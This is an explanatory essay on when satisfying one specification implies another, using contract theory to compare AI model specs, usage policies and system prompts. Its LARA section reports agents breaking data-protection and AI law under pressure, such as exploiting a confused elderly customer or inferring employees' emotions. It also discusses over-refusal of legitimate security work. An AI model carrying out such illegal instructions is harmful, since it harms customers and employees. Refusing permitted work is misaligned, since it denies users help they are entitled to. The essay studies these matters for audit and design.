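# When Satisfying One Specification of Model Behavior Implies Satisfying Another

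## What it means for one specification to imply another

A specification is any set of requirements on how a system behaves. An AI model in commercial use is subject to several specifications at once. Its developer publishes a model specification that describes how the model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The developer also has a usage policy, which sets rules for what customers may do with the model. A company that builds a product on the model writes its own instructions. Legislators pass laws, and safety engineers write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. These documents have different authors and purposes, but they overlap a good deal.

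Suppose an auditor tests a model against document P, which overlaps with document Q, and the model passes. In the best case, the model must also comply with Q, and a second audit would waste money. In the worst case, passing P is no evidence of complying with Q, even though the two documents read alike.

Compliance professionals face this question constantly and answer it mostly by careful reading. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (2024), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives experts a method for showing how complying with one standard helps with another. The expert takes a requirement from each text and records whether one is a subset or superset of the other, or whether they are equal, overlapping or unrelated. The expert also records whether the comparison is of the wording, the meaning,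 or the results of carrying out the requirements, because the answer can depend on that choice. NIST's example is a pair of nearly identical sentences about managing credentials, one for authorized "users" and one for authorized "individuals". Compared by wording, the sentences only overlap, but they are equal in meaning if their sources use the two words for the same people. If not, one may be narrower than the other.

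This work is useful, but it compares the wording of the texts and relies on the expert's judgment. Formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves mathematically that programs meet their requirements, has an exact definition of when complying with one specification means complying with another, based on what each specification allows.

### Behaviors and sets of behaviors

A behavior, or trace, is one complete record of what a system and its surroundings do. For a chatbot, it might be a conversation. For an agent, which is a model that acts through software tools, it also includes the tool calls. *Soteria* (2026), a paper on verified planning for such agents, represents a trace as a list of entries, each containing the tool, the arguments the agent passed to it and the result it returned. The record includes the surroundings because requirements often concern them. For example,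 a behavior includes whether a company's payment records were accurate on a given day, although a transcript of the agent's words would not show this.

A document divides all possible behaviors into those it allows and those it forbids. Formally, the specification is the set of allowed behaviors. This definition leaves out a lot, including the reasons behind a rule, and it treats two documents without a sentence in common as the same specification if they allow the same behaviors. These omissions are appropriate for the auditor's question.

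A system is also a set of behaviors, consisting of all those it can produce. In *The Algebra of Contracts*, Incer Romeo (2022) defines a system M as satisfying a specification S when M ⊆ S, that is, when every behavior of M is also in S. M therefore fails to satisfy S if it can produce even one behavior outside S, however rarely.

Specification P implies specification Q if every possible system that satisfies P also satisfies Q. This holds exactly when P ⊆ Q. If P ⊆ Q, then any system M that lies inside P also lies inside Q. Conversely, if P allows some behavior b that Q forbids, then a system that could only do b would satisfy P and violate Q, so P does not imply Q. This argument counts any set of behaviors as a possible system, including sets that no engineer could build. If fewer sets count as possible systems, P ⊆ Q still guarantees that P implies Q, but P might also imply Q when P is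 not a subset of Q.

The direction of the inclusion is easy to get wrong. A stricter document allows a smaller set of behaviors, but NIST's relations compare what documents contain, so a text that contains everything in Q and more is a superset of Q. If both documents are plain lists of prohibitions, the longer text allows a subset of the behaviors that Q allows. This relationship can fail for documents with conditions, where the longer document can be the weaker one.

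If P implies Q, then a single behavior that breaks Q proves that the system has also broken P, even if an audit against P found no violations. A system that breaks P may or may not satisfy Q. A specification that contradicts itself allows no behavior, so it implies every specification, because the empty set is a subset of every set. This implication is useless in practice, since no system that does anything can satisfy a contradictory specification.

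Joint compliance is a much weaker relation than implication. It means only that one particular system satisfies both P and Q. Suppose a shopping assistant never talks about medicines. It then complies with a rule against recommending doses above the label and a rule against disparaging rival drug makers. It does so because it avoids the topic, not because either rule implies the other, so an auditor who inferred compliance with one from compliance with the other would be right only by luck. Finding ten more models that satisfy both rules may be good grounds for predicting that a twelfth will too, but it does not establish an implication.

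The difference matters when the system changes. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for verifying machines with learned parts, such as self-driving cars, and notes that even small changes, including fine-tuning, can invalidate all earlier analysis. A finding of joint compliance can be invalidated this way because it is an analysis of one system. An implication between specifications doesn't depend on any system, so after an update the developer must show again that the model satisfies P, but Q still follows from P.

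### Assumptions, guarantees and the saturated guarantee

Most real requirements are conditional. For example, a developer will take responsibility for a model's conduct as long as the customer has configured it properly, or the data it receives are sound. An assume-guarantee contract expresses such a requirement formally as a pair (A, G), where the assumption A is what the surroundings must provide and the guarantee G is what the system must then do. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies these contracts to the tool calls of AI agents. In its customer service example, the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit, under the assumption that a policy service supplies valid authorization information.

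Both A and G are sets of behaviors, and the contract constrains the system only inside A. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, accordingly let a system M satisfy the contract when

M ∩ A ⊆ G,

that is, when every behavior of M that meets the assumption also meets the guarantee. This is equivalent to

M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A,

where ¬A is the set of behaviors in which the assumption fails. The set on the right, "G or not A", is the saturated guarantee. It is the largest system that satisfies the contract, and every other satisfying system lies inside it. So a contract boils down, for purposes of compliance, to a single set of allowed behaviors, and everything about implication applies to it unchanged.

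People write bare guarantees rather than saturated ones, and Incer Romeo uses an amplifier to explain why. The amplifier's contract assumes an input below 2 volts and guarantees that the output equals the input. Saturation turns the guarantee into "the output equals the input, or the input is 2 volts or more". This is logically correct but gives no new information to the engineer, who may already assume the input is below 2 volts. Nobody can recover the bare guarantee from the saturated one either, because different bare guarantees can produce the same saturated set. Under an assumption A, for example, a contract that guarantees G is equivalent to one that guarantees both G and A, though the second looks stricter. Anyone who compares two actual documents therefore has to add "or the assumption is false" to each guarantee.

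A conditional requirement doesn't restrict what a system does when the condition is false. A system that meets the requirement only for that reason satisfies it vacuously. For example, if the authorization service fails, the refund agent can pay out any sum and still satisfy Xiao and colleagues' contract.

### Refinement

Let P have assumption A_P and guarantee G_P, and let Q have A_Q and G_Q. Contract P refines contract Q when two conditions hold:

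1. A_Q ⊆ A_P. The assumption of P is no stronger than that of Q.
2. G_P ∪ ¬A_P ⊆ G_Q ∪ ¬A_Q. The saturated guarantee of P is no weaker than that of Q.

Recent work on different problems still uses this definition. Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026), in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, state it for networks of controllers. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) writes the two conditions as one logical formula and describes them as capturing substitutability, meaning that a component that meets P can be used wherever one that meets Q is needed. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, give a more abstract version, deriving the properties of contracts from a generic notion that covers several rival theories.

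Condition 2 alone ensures that any system satisfying P also satisfies Q. A system satisfies P exactly when it lies inside P's saturated guarantee, so if that set lies inside Q's saturated guarantee, the system also satisfies Q. Condition 1 ensures that a system built to P can be used wherever a system built to Q can, because any surroundings good enough for Q are good enough for P.

Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021), in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, used Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof, to prove that P refines Q if and only if every system that satisfies P satisfies Q and every environment that meets the assumption of Q meets the assumption of P. Refinement is therefore stronger than implication. Benveniste and colleagues had made the same point in passing, writing that refinement, which they call dominance, implies that every system satisfying P satisfies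 Q, "but the converse is not true". Incer Romeo notes that Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport, who worked out how to combine specifications of this kind, insisted that the refining specification have the weaker assumption, although implication does not require it. The extra condition matters when engineers compose a larger system from parts, since each part belongs to the environment of the others.

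For work with actual documents, condition 2 has a handier form:

A_Q ∩ (G_P ∪ ¬A_P) ⊆ G_Q.

The test is whether Q allows everything that P allows in the situations Q covers. If condition 1 also holds, P's assumption never fails in those situations, so the test simplifies to A_Q ∩ G_P ⊆ G_Q.

### From Hoare's logic to Liskov's principle

The idea is older than the vocabulary of contracts. In 1969 Tony Hoare published a logic for proving programs correct. It uses statements of the form {X} c {Y}, which mean that if X is true before program c runs, then Y is true afterwards. Its rule of consequence lets the prover replace X with any stronger condition and Y with any weaker one. For example, if a routine computes the square root of every positive number to six decimal places, the prover can conclude, without re-examining the routine, that it also computes the square root of every number above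 ten to three decimal places.

Bertrand Meyer applied the pattern to whole software components in the programming language Eiffel, where a programmer can define one class of objects as a special case of another. According to Incer Romeo, Meyer's rule is that the special case may weaken the assumptions and strengthen the promises, but not the reverse.

Liskov and Wing's *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (1994) states the aim behind such rules, which is that any property programmers can prove of all objects of a type should also hold for objects of its subtypes. A matching interface is not enough to ensure this. A stack and a queue both let a program put an item in and take an item out, so a compiler that checks only the types of arguments and results could accept either in place of the other. But a stack returns the newest item and a queue the oldest, so a program that expects a stack will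 go wrong with a queue. A stack is, however, a subtype of a bag, a container that may return any item it holds. Returning the newest item is one of the choices the bag's specification allows, so the stack's allowed behaviors are again a subset of the bag's. Programmers call the requirement on subtypes the Liskov substitution principle, a name Robert Martin gave it. Hillel Wayne, who writes about software, restates it as a testing rule that a class should pass all of its parent class's black-box tests, which check only outward behavior.

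Liskov and Wing's rule for results is slightly stricter than condition 2 because it compares the bare promises. Suppose the parent's routine requires a nonnegative number and returns its square root, while the child's routine accepts any number and returns zero for negative ones. The pair fails the bare comparison because the child's promise does not imply the parent's for an input of −4. But a caller who respects the parent's requirement will never supply −4, so the pair passes the saturated comparison, which is the right result for compliance.

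### A refund agent

Suppose a shop runs an agent that can issue refunds. A behavior is one customer session, described by whether the payment records were accurate, whether the customer had logged in, and, for each refund, the amount and whether a manager had approved it.

Policy P assumes that the payment records are accurate. It guarantees that every refund in the session has approval and is at most 100 euros. Policy Q makes the same assumption and guarantees only that every refund is at most 200 euros.

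P refines Q. The assumptions are identical, so condition 1 holds. Condition 2 holds because in any session in the saturated guarantee of P, either the records were inaccurate or every refund had approval and was at most 100 euros, and so under the 200 euro limit in Q. In both cases the session is also in the saturated guarantee of Q. An auditor who has established that the agent satisfies P can therefore sign off on Q without further tests. The reverse inference fails because, when the records are accurate, an approved refund of 150 euros satisfies Q but breaks P.

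A revised policy, P′, keeps the guarantee of P unchanged but assumes both that the payment records are accurate and that the customer has logged in. The added assumption releases the agent from every obligation toward customers who have not logged in, even though it looks like extra caution. If the records are accurate and the agent pays an anonymous visitor 500 euros without approval, P′ allows the payment because the visitor has not logged in. Q forbids it because Q's assumption is true and the payment exceeds 200 euros.

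| Payment records | Customer | Refund | P | P′ | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| accurate | logged in | €80, approved | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| accurate | logged in | €150, approved | broken | broken | satisfied |
| inaccurate | logged in | €900, no approval | satisfied vacuously | satisfied vacuously | satisfied vacuously |
| accurate | not logged in | €500, no approval | broken | satisfied vacuously | broken |

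The last row shows that P′ does not imply Q, even though the guarantee of P′ is still stricter than that of Q and P′ has more words than P. An ordinary agent could satisfy P′ and violate Q by being scrupulous with customers who have logged in and careless with everyone else.

Some systems still satisfy both P′ and Q, such as an agent that never refunds anyone more than 60 euros and always gets approval. This is joint compliance, and a test suite built on that agent would not reveal that satisfying one document no longer guarantees satisfying the other.

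The policy refines Q again if we move the login from the assumption to the guarantee, so that the agent must pay refunds only to customers who have logged in. A missing login then restricts the agent instead of excusing it. Xiao and colleagues draw a related distinction between an assumption and a trigger. A refund request is a trigger because it is part of the guarantee and creates a duty during the session. Its absence does not mean that anything is wrong with the surroundings.

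Satisfying one specification can imply satisfying another even when the first makes a stronger assumption. Suppose a third version, P″, assumes that the records are accurate and that the agent has a refund tool in the session. Without the tool there are no refunds, so none exceeds 200 euros and Q still holds. Condition 2 is therefore true, and any agent that satisfies P″ also satisfies Q. But condition 1 is false, so P″ does not refine Q. A shop that relied on Q could run the agent without the tool, for example to answer questions about opening hours. Such sessions don't meet the assumptions of P″, so if P″ also had a clause on customer privacy, that clause would not apply to them.

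All of this depends on the convention that a session satisfies a contract whenever the contract's assumption is false, and not everyone who writes contracts for AI agents follows it. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying business agents, a session satisfies its contract only when the preconditions hold, the session passes grading and the agent stays within every set limit. Under that stricter reading, the anonymous visitor's session does not satisfy P′, and every session that satisfies P′ also satisfies Q, so P′ now implies Q when it did not before. The drawback is that an agent fails whenever the payment records are wrong, however well it behaved. Xiao and colleagues avoid the choice by giving each finished session one of three verdicts: failed assumption, broken guarantee, or everything else. That seems better for an audit report, because readers can see how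 many of the passes were vacuous.

### Four questions for a pair of documents

The analysis turns into four questions for anyone who wants to infer compliance with Q from compliance with P.

1. *Do the documents bind the same party in the same vocabulary?* Inclusion makes no sense between a set of things that customers do and a set of things that a model does, so a rule whose duty-bearer is the customer cannot by itself imply a rule for the model. Shared words can hide the problem. In *Soteria* a tool's precondition is a duty of the agent, which must not call the tool unless the precondition holds; in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* the preconditions describe the situation in which the agent finds itself. Where the vocabularies differ, somebody has to supply a translation. Liskov and Wing require two of them: a map between the names of operations, and an "abstraction function" that turns each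 legal stack into a legal bag by forgetting the order of the items. A translation is a substantive claim and can be false, as with NIST's users and individuals. It can also depend on outside facts. A cap in dollars implies a cap in euros only given an exchange rate, and the inference then runs from P together with that rate.

2. *Are the assumptions compatible?* The thing to check is whether P covers every situation that Q covers. If it does not, the gap is the place to look for counterexamples, and the inference survives only if Q's guarantee is bound to hold there anyway, as it was for the agent without a refund tool. It is also worth asking who makes the assumptions true. Kanno and colleagues describe networks in which each member's contract assumes good conduct by the others. Such contracts can admit behavior in which every member breaks its guarantee, each with the excuse that another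 broke it first, and on paper all of them comply.

3. *Is the guarantee at least as strong?* In the situations that Q covers, whatever P allows must be something that Q allows. With two spending caps this is arithmetic. In general it can be very hard, and Vin and colleagues point out that for some contract languages no algorithm can settle every case. Their tool therefore accepts proofs from outside and has Lean, another proof checker, verify them. The proofs for their emergency-braking example took significant time by hand. For a drone example of similar complexity, the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote the proofs in a few minutes. No proof checker can begin, however, until someone has decided what the sentences of a policy allow. And some requirements, such as treating like customers alike, are hyperproperties: they concern a system's whole set of behaviors, and no single session can satisfy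 or break them.

4. *Does the system really satisfy P?* An implication between documents is worth nothing to a system that breaks the first one. An audit observes a finite number of sessions, while satisfaction concerns every session that the system could produce, and the distance between the two depends on what holds the system to the rule. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of programs that hand some of their steps to a language model, ranks the possibilities. At the bottom are constraints that the programmer merely states in the prompt and never verifies. Above them are constraints that the program checks, rejecting or repairing any reply that violates them. At the top are constraints that the model cannot violate because it lacks the means, as when it has no access to the relevant tool. If the evidence is statistical, it still transfers across a refinement: Vin and colleagues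 prove that a lower bound on the probability of satisfying P is, with the same confidence, a lower bound for any Q that P refines.

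## A usage policy and a model specification

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, list forbidden uses of its models, from weapons development to real-money gambling. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out which instructions the models should follow and what they should refuse. Both documents deal with weapons, crime, privacy and manipulation, but a company that has checked its product against one still has to check it against the other, mainly because the two documents bind different parties.

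OpenAI also revises the two documents on separate schedules. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list two revisions to the Model Spec since the October 2025 version. The December 2025 revision added principles for teenage users, and the August 2026 revision covered teenagers again, false premises and the limits of what models can do. Neither entry mentions a change to the ranking of instructions. According to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), the company clarified its restrictions on training rival models and set approval requirements for businesses that resell access. Anyone who relies on an implication between the two documents has to check it again whenever either one changes.

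### Three pairs of clauses

| Subject | Usage policies | Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Customers cannot use the services for "weapons development, procurement, or use" | OpenAI commits itself to the principle that nobody should use its models to create "cyber, biological or nuclear weapons" |
| Crime | Customers cannot use the services for "illicit activities, goods, or services" | The model must avoid behavior that could "violate laws" |
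| Safeguards | Customers cannot use the services for "circumventing our safeguards" | The model should not let lower-ranking messages influence how it interprets higher-ranking rules |

The usage policies always place the duty on the customer, who may lose access for breaking a rule, while the Model Spec usually places it on the model. The Model Spec's sentence about weapons is an exception. It is one of the "red-line principles" that OpenAI presents as its own commitments in an overview written mainly for human readers. The model's own duty comes later, in a rule on information hazards that neither developers nor users can override. That rule bars the model from giving detailed, actionable steps that would facilitate violence, terrorism, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The two documents also differ in scope, since the usage policies cover conventional weapons, which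 the red-line principle does not mention, although it lists only examples.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) confirms that the Model Spec describes the model, while the usage policies describe how people should use the products. Anthropic divides its documents the same way. Its *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its services, while *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, addresses Claude itself.

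The Model Spec ranks instructions by level of authority, and the usage policies also have no level of their own. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's system-level rules rank next, followed by instructions from developers (the companies that build on the model), instructions from users, and guidelines, which context alone is enough to override. Root rules come only from the Model Spec and the detailed policies it contains. A developer who wants the model to follow the usage policies can paste them into the prompt, but they then have only the authority of a developer's instruction.

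### Why neither document implies the other

The two documents can be compared even though they place duties on different parties. A trace records what both the customer and the model do, so each document can divide the same conversations into allowed and forbidden ones. Two conversations are enough to show that neither document's set of allowed conversations contains the other's.

In one conversation, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model responds by stressing that the user must first justify the venture ethically. OpenAI gives this response as an example of a Model Spec violation, though the user has done nothing the usage policies forbid. In the other, a user asks the model to assemble a profile of a former partner's private life, and the model declines. The model has behaved well, but the user has broken the usage policies, which forbid even attempts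 to compromise other people's privacy.

The model has to meet the Model Spec whether or not customers obey the usage policies. In the language of contracts, customers are part of the model's surroundings. Treating the usage policies as the assumption and the Model Spec as the guarantee would mean that the model has to behave as specified only if customers obey the policies. A user who asked for help with a bomb would then release the model from all its duties when they mattered most. OpenAI clearly doesn't intend this, since the Model Spec lists harmful instructions from users and developers as one of the three main risks it addresses.

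### Building a bridge

To get from one document to the other, we need an extra premise that turns duties of customers into duties of the model. An obvious candidate is:

*If customers may not use the service for X, the model must not help with X.*

Only some of the rules that developers publish can bind a model. Refusing works well when a user asks for help with a bomb, but for some entries in OpenAI's usage policies, the model has nothing to refuse. For example, a business that resells direct access to OpenAI's models without the company's approval breaks the policy through its business arrangement, not through any conversation with the model.

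Other breaches happen after the model has finished responding. OpenAI forbids customers to train a rival model on its models' outputs, even if they obtained the outputs through ordinary use and only later decided to train on them. In such cases, no rule about the model's conduct in the conversation could have prevented the breach, except a rule against answering.

The bridge rule is harder to apply when users lie. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, a user says he runs a small shop and asks which shoplifting methods he should look out for. The ideal response lists some common methods, and the non-ideal one refuses. If a thief sends the same message, he breaks the usage policies, because he is using the service for an illicit activity. Whether the model breaks the bridge rule by answering him depends on what "help with X" means.

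Suppose it means giving assistance that in fact serves X. The model must then answer the shopkeeper, as OpenAI recommends, and refuse the thief. But the two conversations are identical up to the model's reply, and the model has no other information to tell them apart. It will therefore give both users the same reply or, if it chooses at random, the same chances of each reply. No model can satisfy both requirements, even though they are logically consistent, since each conversation on its own has replies that they allow.

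A weaker bridge avoids this problem:

*If customers may not use the service for X, the model must not help when the conversation gives it good reason to believe that the customer intends X.*

A model can obey this rule and still give the thief his list. The thief has then violated the usage policies without the model breaking any rule. When a rule is written so that the model can follow it, the model's compliance no longer shows that the customer complied. OpenAI acknowledges that the model can rely only on what is in the interaction, which rarely reveals the user's intent or what the user will do with the answer.

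Harmless uses cause the opposite problem. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to look for security holes in her own company's server. OpenAI forbids breaching "another's system or property", but this server belongs to her company, and Anthropic explicitly permits security testing with the owner's authorization. An intruder could make the same request in the same words. A model that refuses everything resembling a forbidden use will satisfy either version of the bridge, but it will also refuse the engineer, and the Model Spec requires it to honor her request unless a higher-ranking rule forbids it. The bridge carries over only prohibitions, and much of the Model Spec consists of duties to help.

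Exceptions make this worse, because OpenAI can exempt particular partners from some restrictions for approved uses under agreed conditions. The exemption is in a contract, so a model that applies the general list will refuse an approved partner unless someone tells it about the approval. For similar reasons, a refusal is poor evidence that a customer violated the policy. Anthropic warns that triggering one of its automatic blocks "does not by itself indicate a violation" of its policy.

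### The facts that a bridge needs

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two software engineering researchers, gave a general account of this kind of gap in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). They distinguished a requirement R, which describes what people want to be true in the world, from a specification S, which describes what a machine must do at the points where it meets the world. S alone hardly ever ensures R. It does so only together with K, a set of facts about the world that hold regardless of what the machine does. In terms of sets of behaviors, the claim is

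S ∩ K ⊆ R.

Elsewhere, Jackson and Zave use the example of a turnstile at a zoo. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying. The turnstile can detect coins and lock or unlock its barrier, so its specification might be to unlock for one visitor after each payment. Meeting this specification achieves the zoo's aim only if visitors cannot get in while the barrier is locked. If visitors can climb over the fence, they can enter without paying even though the turnstile meets its specification.

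K resembles the assumption of a contract, but it plays a different role. An assumption limits what the system is required to do, so if it fails, the system has not violated the contract. K is a claim about the world, and if it is false, the argument for R fails. A provider that wants to prevent thefts then gains little from knowing that the model did not violate its specification.

In the shoplifter example, R is that no customer uses the service to plan a theft, and S is the weaker bridge. S ensures R only if K includes at least the claims that people who plan thefts reveal this in the conversation and that they cannot get what they need by asking innocent questions. Both claims are often false, so the inference is useless even though it is logically valid.

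Writing K out does show where a provider could act. For example, it could verify facts about users that would otherwise be hidden. Through its Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic lets people who do security work apply for access with adjusted safeguards. The engineer can then establish who she is before the conversation starts, instead of asking the model to take her word. A verified user could still lie later, but the program replaces an unrealistic assumption about strangers with a more plausible one about people the company has checked.

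Another approach is to write a specification for the whole product instead of the model alone. OpenAI points out that its products also include monitoring and policy enforcement. A specification that covers these could require the company to detect thieves across many conversations and close their accounts. Such measures usually take effect after the misuse, so they support only the weaker requirement that nobody can keep misusing the service for long, which may be the most a provider can honestly promise.

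### What the LARA studies measured

Even a sound bridge would help only if models followed their specifications. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as partly a target that its models do not yet fully meet. The Aithos Foundation, which researches AI decision-making, has tested how agents behave when a business instruction conflicts with the law. Its first report, *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance* (2026), introduced a testing tool, LARA (Legal Assessment for Real-world Agents).

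LARA places a model in a simulated business with tools such as email, calendars and customer records. Each of its ten scenarios targets one provision of the EU's AI Act or of its data protection law, the GDPR. In one, the agent has instructions to offer upgrades to every customer, and an elderly woman contacts it, worried by routine notifications from her device. Exploiting her confusion to make a sale would be illegal. In another, a team leader asks for an overview of employees' engagement based on their work messages. Producing it would mean inferring their emotions, which is prohibited.

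A second AI system, the auditor, plays the user and makes up the tool call results. Aithos designed the auditor to pressure the tested model, and it can read that model's internal reasoning to find ways past any resistance. Three AI judges then read the transcript alongside the text of the law and decide whether the model complied. Human reviewers, including lawyers, checked the verdicts and corrected them where necessary. Across more than 3,000 runs, the AI judgments matched the human ones 96.7% of the time.

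The twelve models in the first report complied with the law in 7% to 54% of runs. None ever refused the request about employees' emotions. Every scenario was built so that the agent could reach its goal only by breaking the law, so Aithos cautions that these rates do not estimate how often agents break the law in ordinary use. They are better evidence of how well models resist such instructions under pressure.

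Critics objected that nobody had told the models to follow EU law. Aithos responded with two further studies in *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026). In the first, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deploying company gives the model. The new prompt named the jurisdiction, told the model to obey EU law and its provider's usage policy, quoted the relevant provisions, and gave worked examples of breaches, including the patterns that the scenarios tested.

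Average legal compliance rose from 31% to 44%. The best model reached nearly 70%, and no open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) got above 39%. So a company deploying an agent cannot make it obey the law in these situations by prompting alone. The company could add filters, separate monitoring models or human review, but the study didn't test these.

Readers of the study also objected in the comments that the models had received contradictory orders, since the prompt still contained the business instructions that required breaking the law alongside the new instruction to obey it. They said the title could suggest that the models had broken the law on their own initiative. Another commenter replied that such contradictions are realistic because a company's legal and marketing departments might write different parts of a prompt. The commenter added that a model should at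 least object when it notices the conflict.

Both points seem right, and the Model Spec helps to separate them. If a developer tells the model both to obey the law and to do something illegal, the two instructions have the same authority, so ranking developers above users does not resolve the conflict. The root rule against violating laws does, if it covers illegal acts a model carries out for a developer. On that reading, an OpenAI model that fails such a test violates the Model Spec. If a provider has only a usage policy for its customers, its model may have no published rule that resolves the conflict.

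### How a run can be illegal and within policy

For the other study, Aithos had judge models reread the transcripts of the original runs, which did not include the added legal instructions, and decide whether each model had done something its own maker forbids. Violations occurred in 2% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the lowest rate, and 79% for Grok 4.3, the highest. Nine of the sixteen models violated their makers' rules in most of their runs.

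These figures are weaker evidence than the legal ones. A lawyer helped Aithos verify the legal verdicts, but the policy scores are the judges' raw output, because usage policies are vague and there is no agreed set of correct answers to check against. Aithos also acknowledges that most of the policies bind users or deployers, and that only OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution make real commitments about the model's behavior. The study's reference list includes the Model Spec rather than OpenAI's usage policies, but for Grok it includes an acceptable use policy. If the judges worked from those documents, they scored OpenAI's models against the models' own duties, but Grok against its customers' duties. The wide range of scores therefore partly reflects differences between the documents.

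The results for Opus 4.8 are odd for another reason. According to the follow-up, none of the eighteen models tested by then had complied with the law in more than 56% of the original runs. Opus 4.8 must therefore have broken the law in at least 44% of its runs, while breaking Anthropic's policy in only 2%. If both figures describe the same runs, at least 42% of them broke the law but not the policy.

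But Aithos also found that no usage policy unambiguously allowed any of the scenarios. Anthropic currently forbids customers from using its services to "Violate any other applicable laws or regulations in your jurisdiction". If a policy contains that clause, every illegal use breaks the policy, so no illegal run should be within policy. Aithos cites an earlier version of the policy, from September 2025, but the puzzle arises for any version with such a clause.

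Part of the answer may be that scenarios and runs are judged differently. A scenario is arguably forbidden if someone could reasonably read the policy as forbidding some part of it. A run counts as a violation only if a judge decides that the model did something forbidden, and a lenient judge could pass many runs in a doubtful scenario. This probably explains less for Claude than for other models, because Aithos names the combinations of provider and scenario in which the policy is ambiguous, and none involves Anthropic.

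A change in who bears the duty seems a better explanation. A company that instructs its agent to exploit a confused pensioner has arguably broken the usage policy already, whether or not the agent obeys. If the judges had scored the customer's conduct, they would have found violations in nearly every run, and the rates would hardly have differed between models. They must therefore have scored the model's conduct, which means they somehow converted the customer's duties into duties for the model. A judge might well carry over a specific ban, such as the one on bots that claim to be human, but not the general ban on illegal use, reasoning that obeying the law is the customer's job. An agent could then break the GDPR on the customer's instructions and still pass.

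Mistakes by the judges could also account for some of the gap. Aithos has published its test runs, so other researchers could compare the two verdicts run by run. The most informative transcripts to reread would be those that failed on the law but passed on policy, to see which party the judge treated as bound by the policy.

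## A broad specification and the instructions beneath it

A developer's instructions and the Model Spec both bind the model, so comparing them does not require relating one party's duties to another's. Suppose a company has tested its agent thoroughly against its own system prompt and found no violations. Whether this implies that the agent also complies with the Model Spec, which ranks above the prompt, depends mainly on whether the prompt can only add restrictions or can also remove them.

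### What can override what

The five levels of authority in OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) differ in who can issue instructions and in what it takes to override them.

| Level | Source | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, through the Model Spec and its detailed policies | nothing |
| System | OpenAI, through the same texts or a system message | root rules and OpenAI's system messages |
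| Developer | companies that build on the model, plus some defaults in the Model Spec | higher levels; for the defaults, also an explicit instruction from a developer |
| User | people who use the product, plus some defaults in the Model Spec | higher levels; for the defaults, also an explicit instruction from a user |
| Guideline | the Model Spec | any higher instruction, even one that is only implied by context |

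Web pages, tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-level instruction gives them some. According to OpenAI's release notes, the top level had the same authority as system messages until September 2025, when OpenAI renamed it "Root" and moved it above them.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec again on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new version groups its guidance under five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes the updated ranking: OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one.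 OpenAI changed some defaults, so examples from the 2025 text show how the ranking works but may not reflect what each default now requires.

To decide what to do, the model first collects every instruction that might be relevant from the Model Spec and the conversation, then discards those that do not apply. An instruction does not apply if it conflicts with the letter or implied intent of a higher-level instruction, if a later message at the same level replaces it, or if it seems to be a mistake. So testing the agent against the company's prompt doesn't show whether it complies with the Model Spec. If one of the company's instructions conflicts with a root rule, an agent that follows it passes the company's test but violates the Model Spec. Nobody can rule this out without reading both the Model Spec and the prompt.

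Anthropic similarly supplements Claude's constitution with narrower guidelines on particular subjects. Under the version of the constitution published in January 2026, the constitution prevails if the two conflict. Anthropic expects the guidelines to refine choices within the range of ethical actions, so following a guideline should normally comply with the constitution too. But the rule about conflicts is for cases where a guideline turns out to be wrong, and in those cases a model that follows the guideline violates the constitution.

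### When lower rules can only narrow

Some systems prevent lower rules from loosening higher ones. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a checkpoint that decides whether an AI agent's proposed action, such as a bank transfer, may go ahead. A root policy contains constraints that nobody can override, and an operational policy contains the restrictions that a particular business adds. Either policy can forbid an action or require evidence for it, such as a manager's approval. The checkpoint lets an action through only if both policies permit it and all the required evidence is valid. Missing, expired or conflicting evidence blocks the action.

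Let Allow(K, P) be the set of actions that pass under both policies, and Allow(K, ∅) the set that would pass if the business had added nothing. Then

Allow(K, P) ⊆ Allow(K, ∅).

Wu and colleagues call this property root-policy dominance. Any action in the first set has passed both the root policy's test and the operational policy's. Removing the operational policy leaves the root policy's test unchanged, so the action still passes. By the same argument, adding another rule to P can only shrink the set of permitted actions, as long as the checkpoint requires actions to pass the new rule as well as the old ones.

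This depends on the operational policy having no power to change what K, the root policy, permits, what evidence it requires, or how the checkpoint interprets those requirements. The argument about added rules also fails if somebody deletes, replaces, reinterprets or reorders rules in the operational policy. Wu and colleagues therefore do not accept a later version number or a longer list of rules as proof that a new policy is no more permissive than the old one.

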